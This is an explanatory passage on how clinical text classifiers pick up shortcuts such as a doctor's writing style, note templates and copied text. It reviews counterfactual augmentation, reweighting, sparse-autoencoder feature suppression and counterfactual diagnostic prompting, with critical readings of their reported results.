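Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain doctors, so a doctor's writing style can help predict the diagnosis. In the invented collection of 1,000 notes, suppose one doctor wrote 160 of the 200 pneumonia notes and 40 of the other 800. A classifier that answers "yes" when it recognises this doctor's style and "no" otherwise would be right 92% of the time. At a hospital with the same proportion of pneumonia notes, but where the doctor wrote a fifth of the notes in each group, it would be right 68% of the time.

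Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, proposed adding, for each note, the versions that other caregivers would have written about the same patient. The patient's condition stays the same whoever writes the note, so style no longer predicts it. The classifier $h$ then minimises its average error over all versions:

$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell\big(h(\hat x_i(c)),\, y_i\big)$$

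Here $N$ is the number of notes, $K$ the number of caregivers, $\hat x_i(c)$ an estimate of note $i$ as caregiver $c$ would have written it, $y_i$ the correct label, and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong prediction.

Nobody can observe what another caregiver would have written, so estimating it requires a causal assumption:

$$X(c) \perp C \mid M$$

Among patients with the same recorded data $M$ (medications, laboratory results and vital signs), the assignment of a caregiver $C$ must be unrelated to the note $X(c)$ that each caregiver would have written. Suppose one doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A model that learns this doctor's style from the notes alone may add high blood pressure to another patient's note. Giving the model the patient's real vital signs helps prevent this. This condition fails if the hospital assigns doctors based on something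 missing from the recorded data, such as how ill a patient looked on arrival.

Feder and colleagues describe two ways of producing the new versions. In one, a language model sees the target caregiver's notes on similar patients and rewrites the original note in their style. The other produces no text, and the main clinical results come from this one. It starts from the embedding of patient $i$'s earlier progress note. It then adds the difference between the discharge summary and the progress note of a matched patient $j$, whose discharge summary the target caregiver wrote:

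$$\hat x_i(c) = x_{i,\text{progress}} + \big(x_{j,\text{discharge}} - x_{j,\text{progress}}\big)$$

This approach adapts difference-in-differences, a method from economics, and assumes that a given caregiver would have shifted the embeddings of similar patients by the same amount.

Feder and colleagues trained BERT-type classifiers on MIMIC-III and tested them on other collections. The method raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 for finding clinical conditions in the 2010 i2b2 notes, but did not improve either on MIMIC-III itself. The gain was smaller for detecting personal details that remain in de-identified notes.

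| Training data | F1 on MIMIC-III | F1 on unfamiliar notes |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| Original notes, reweighted | 79.9 | 70.0 |
| With generated examples, no matching of patients | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| With estimated versions by other caregivers | 79.7 | 71.9 |

We would expect this pattern if the original classifier had relied on a shortcut, but it is less certain that the shortcut was style. The added difference also contains whatever happened to patient $j$ between the two notes, and the matched patients have the same label. Mixing such patients might help by itself. Adding differences from matched patients whose caregiver did *not* change would show how much this mixing helps.

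The gain from reweighting is better evidence that the caregiver matters, because reweighting adds no text. It gives each note the weight

$$w_i = \frac{p(y_i)\,p(c_i)}{p(y_i, c_i)}$$

so that caregiver and label become independent. In the invented collection, the 160 pneumonia notes by the one doctor count a quarter each, and the 40 by other doctors count four times each. The drawback is that the classifier now depends heavily on those 40 notes. If the doctor had written all 200, there would be nothing to reweight.

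With unlimited data, reweighting finds the best classifier, but adding more notes doesn't remove the errors in estimated notes. Estimated notes can still do better when data is limited. In a simulation with 600 training examples, they generally beat reweighting, even when the edits moved the style only about a fifth of the way to the target. With much more data, reweighting did better than notes edited this poorly.

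A test on restaurant reviews is easier to interpret because the researchers created the shortcut themselves. They selected reviews so that mentioning food had a 0.72 correlation with the overall rating, then had GPT-4 rewrite reviews to mention food more or less. Training with the rewritten reviews raised accuracy from 64% to 75% on test data where the correlation had changed, compared with 68% for reweighting. On the ordinary dataset, accuracy fell from 85% to 84%. Planting a known cue in clinical notes would allow an equally clear test.

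### Templates and separators

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, try to remove the influence of a note's layout. Their method, CAST, predicts death within 30 days of leaving hospital from 49,832 discharge notes in MIMIC-IV, about 1,830 of which belong to patients who died. Mu and Chen first train a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then labels each feature three times, based on the ten passages where the feature is strongest.

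CAST suppresses a feature only if all three runs classify it as an artefact of formatting or de-identification that is unrelated to mortality. Examples are line breaks, semicolons between list items, and the placeholders that replace names and dates. CAST subtracts these features from the activations at one layer and then trains the layers above on the result. For comparison, Mu and Chen also deleted visible artefacts from the text before ordinary fine-tuning.

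| Model and layer | AUROC, ordinary fine-tuning | AUROC, artefacts deleted from text | AUROC, CAST | Gain from CAST, in points | The same gain on MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | +1.8 | +2.4 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

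The figures are for one of the three types of autoencoder tested. MIMIC-III comes from the same hospital but has older notes, different templates and different doctors. Mu and Chen say they don't treat it as a test of distribution shift.

The average gain is 1.2 points on MIMIC-IV and 0.9 on MIMIC-III. If the suppressed features were shortcuts, losing them should have lowered performance on MIMIC-IV, where training and test notes share the same correlations. The improvement there suggests that many of them were noise rather than shortcuts. A model can easily overfit to noise when it has so few deaths to learn from.

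Blocking artefacts improved predictions. In a control, blocking an equal number of mortality-related features made them worse, which shows that the choice of features matters.

Mu and Chen also report large gains in F1, but these depend mostly on the cut-off, the probability above which the model predicts death. For Clinical-Longformer at layer 11, F1 rose from 0.176 to 0.279 with a fixed cut-off of 0.5. It rose only from 0.329 to 0.341 when each model used the cut-off that worked best on separate validation data. With these cut-offs, none of the eight comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning in the main tests showed a significant improvement. Each model comes from a single training run, so the tests don't account for variation between runs.

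With CAST, the predicted risks were usually closer to the real ones but still far too high. The best Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better) was 0.051. Predicting the average risk of 3.6% for every patient would score 0.035. The training counts each death about 26 times as heavily as a survival, which inflates the predictions.

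### Copied text

Doctors often copy passages from earlier notes, which fills the record with repetition. In *"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, Liu and colleagues (2022) removed duplicated text with two methods and compared the results on four prediction tasks. Removing it rarely hurt performance much and sometimes improved it significantly. The researchers could also turn correct predictions into wrong ones just by adding duplicates to a note.

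Adding duplicates is a kind of invariance test, since a second copy of a paragraph adds no information about the patient. The changed answers are therefore good evidence that the models reacted to repetition. The improvement from removing duplicates is more ambiguous. If a model can process only a limited number of tokens, removing duplicates also makes room for text that would otherwise have been cut off. Giving the model the same passages with and without duplicates would separate the two effects.

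Repetition can also be informative, because a diagnosis that doctors record every day for a week is probably still current. A program that keeps only the first mention loses that information.

### Editing the case before answering

Retraining requires access to a model's weights. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and has it test its own diagnosis. The model chooses up to five medical specialists for the case and proposes three diagnoses. Playing each specialist, it then edits the findings that support a diagnosis, for instance by changing "fever present" to "no fever", and diagnoses the edited case. The specialists discuss the results, and if fewer than three quarters of them agree, a judge, also played by the model, decides.

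Across three datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy for all seven models tested. Four of them illustrate the range.

| Model | Step-by-step prompt | Best alternative method | Counterfactual editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 35.4% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.6% | 38.7% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.7% | 51.1% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.5% | 58.1% | 62.1% |

You et al. emphasise Llama's gain of 13.2 points over a step-by-step prompt, but giving Llama five worked examples already achieved most of that. Compared with the best alternative for each of the seven models, the gains were 1.5 to 4.4 points, and none was statistically significant.

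They also removed the editing step, and Llama's accuracy on 30 cases fell from 43.3% (13 correct) to 23.3% (7 correct). The complete system scored only 22.7% on the main test of 100 cases from the same dataset, so these 30 were unusually favourable to it. The team also tried other settings on this dataset and found that most of the settings it had chosen performed best, so they may be partly tuned to these cases.

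The method requires many more model responses than an ordinary prompt, which needs only one. With five specialists and three diagnoses, the first round alone involves at least 15 edited cases, each of which needs a new diagnosis. The researchers therefore used only 80 to 100 cases per dataset, and about 50 for the two larger models.

There is also a problem with how the system measures the effect of an edit. The "counterfactual probability gap" is

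$$\text{CPG} = \big|\,p(d \mid x) - p(\hat d \mid x')\,\big|$$

where $d$ is the diagnosis for the original case $x$, and $\hat d$ is the diagnosis for the edited case $x'$. These can be different diseases. If an edit changes the answer from pneumonia at 90% to embolism at 90%, the gap is zero even though the edit overturned the diagnosis. When the system chooses which edits to discuss, it also considers how different the two diagnoses are, but the specialists still rely on the gap. In the published example, removing the normal heart findings changed the diagnosis to a cardiac cause, yet one specialist dismissed those findings because the gap was small.

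Like the removal tests, even a corrected gap would measure only what the model depends on. The model also selects which findings to edit, so it's unlikely to test the effect of a template or a doctor's style. The method may improve diagnoses, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from a good reason.

### When another shortcut takes over

Retraining a classifier on rewritten notes breaks only the correlations that the rewriting changes. Suppose the doctor who wrote most of the pneumonia notes works on a ward with its own template. If a language model rewrites the notes in other doctors' styles but keeps the template, the classifier can rely on the template instead of the style and still get 92% right on data like its training data. To show that the classifier had switched, a tester would have to measure the template's influence before and after retraining.

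The closest evidence comes from Mu and Chen, who suppressed the artefacts and then estimated how much each remaining feature influenced ClinicalBERT. The feature that most increased the predicted risk of death responds to a reassuring finding, a "soft" abdomen with normal bowel sounds. It multiplied the predicted odds of death by about 1.2. A feature for clinical improvement also raised the predicted risk.

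Another feature that raised the predicted risk is labeled in the main results as a worsening of chronic lung disease. But the passage given as typical of it reads "temp > 101.5, worsening pain, drainage", which looks like standard instructions on when to call the doctor after discharge. If so, Gemini mislabeled part of a template as a disease, and the filter left it in. The heading "major surgical or invasive procedure" also still affected predictions, by lowering the risk.

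These features show that the model still used some suspicious cues after suppression. The published estimates cover only the retrained model, so they don't show whether it switched to these cues or already relied on them before retraining.

Counterfactual training examples can also make a model focus too narrowly on the words that were edited. In clinical notes, a model trained on pairs that differ only by "no evidence of" might still miss "was ruled out". *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), a study of general text, calls this narrow focus "myopia" and reports that extra training constraints, which push a model to use more of the relevant evidence, improved performance on unfamiliar data by 1.0 to 5.9%.

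### What rewriting and deletion can remove

A synthetic example from Feder and colleagues shows how changing a note's style can remove clinical evidence. GPT-4 rewrote a discharge summary in the voice of a more concise doctor. The rewrite kept the line "Diagnosis: Pneumonia" but dropped the patient's high blood pressure and the X-ray finding of infiltrates in both lungs. Training on such rewrites would teach a classifier to rely more on the stated diagnosis and less on the X-ray. That may be acceptable for extraction, but it would harm an early-prediction model.

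One safeguard is to list the terms the rewrite must keep. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) does this for notes from MIMIC-III, and in some evaluations also checks that the clinical terms defining the label remain. But a rewrite can keep "pneumonia" and lose "no evidence of", so the check should cover assertion status too.

Adding generated text just to provide more examples can also lower accuracy. In the restaurant test, adding GPT-4 rewrites without matching the reviews lowered accuracy from 85% to 80% on the ordinary data, and from 64% to 62% when the correlation changed. The scores don't show why. One risk is that some labels get a larger share of generated notes than others, for instance because matching patients are easier to find for common diseases. The classifier could then use the language model's style as a clue to the diagnosis.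 Generating the same share of notes for every label removes this clue.

In the CAST study, deleting artefacts from the text lowered the AUROC in three of the four comparisons, by as much as 1.9 points. Mu and Chen acknowledge that artefacts may carry valid clinical information. For example, a model can use a section heading to determine whether "pneumonia" refers to the patient or to a relative.

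A filter that removed all text that looks like a template would also remove some excellent evidence. For example, the features that most lowered the predicted risk of death respond to "activity status: ambulatory - independent", a standard phrase meaning that the patient can walk without help.
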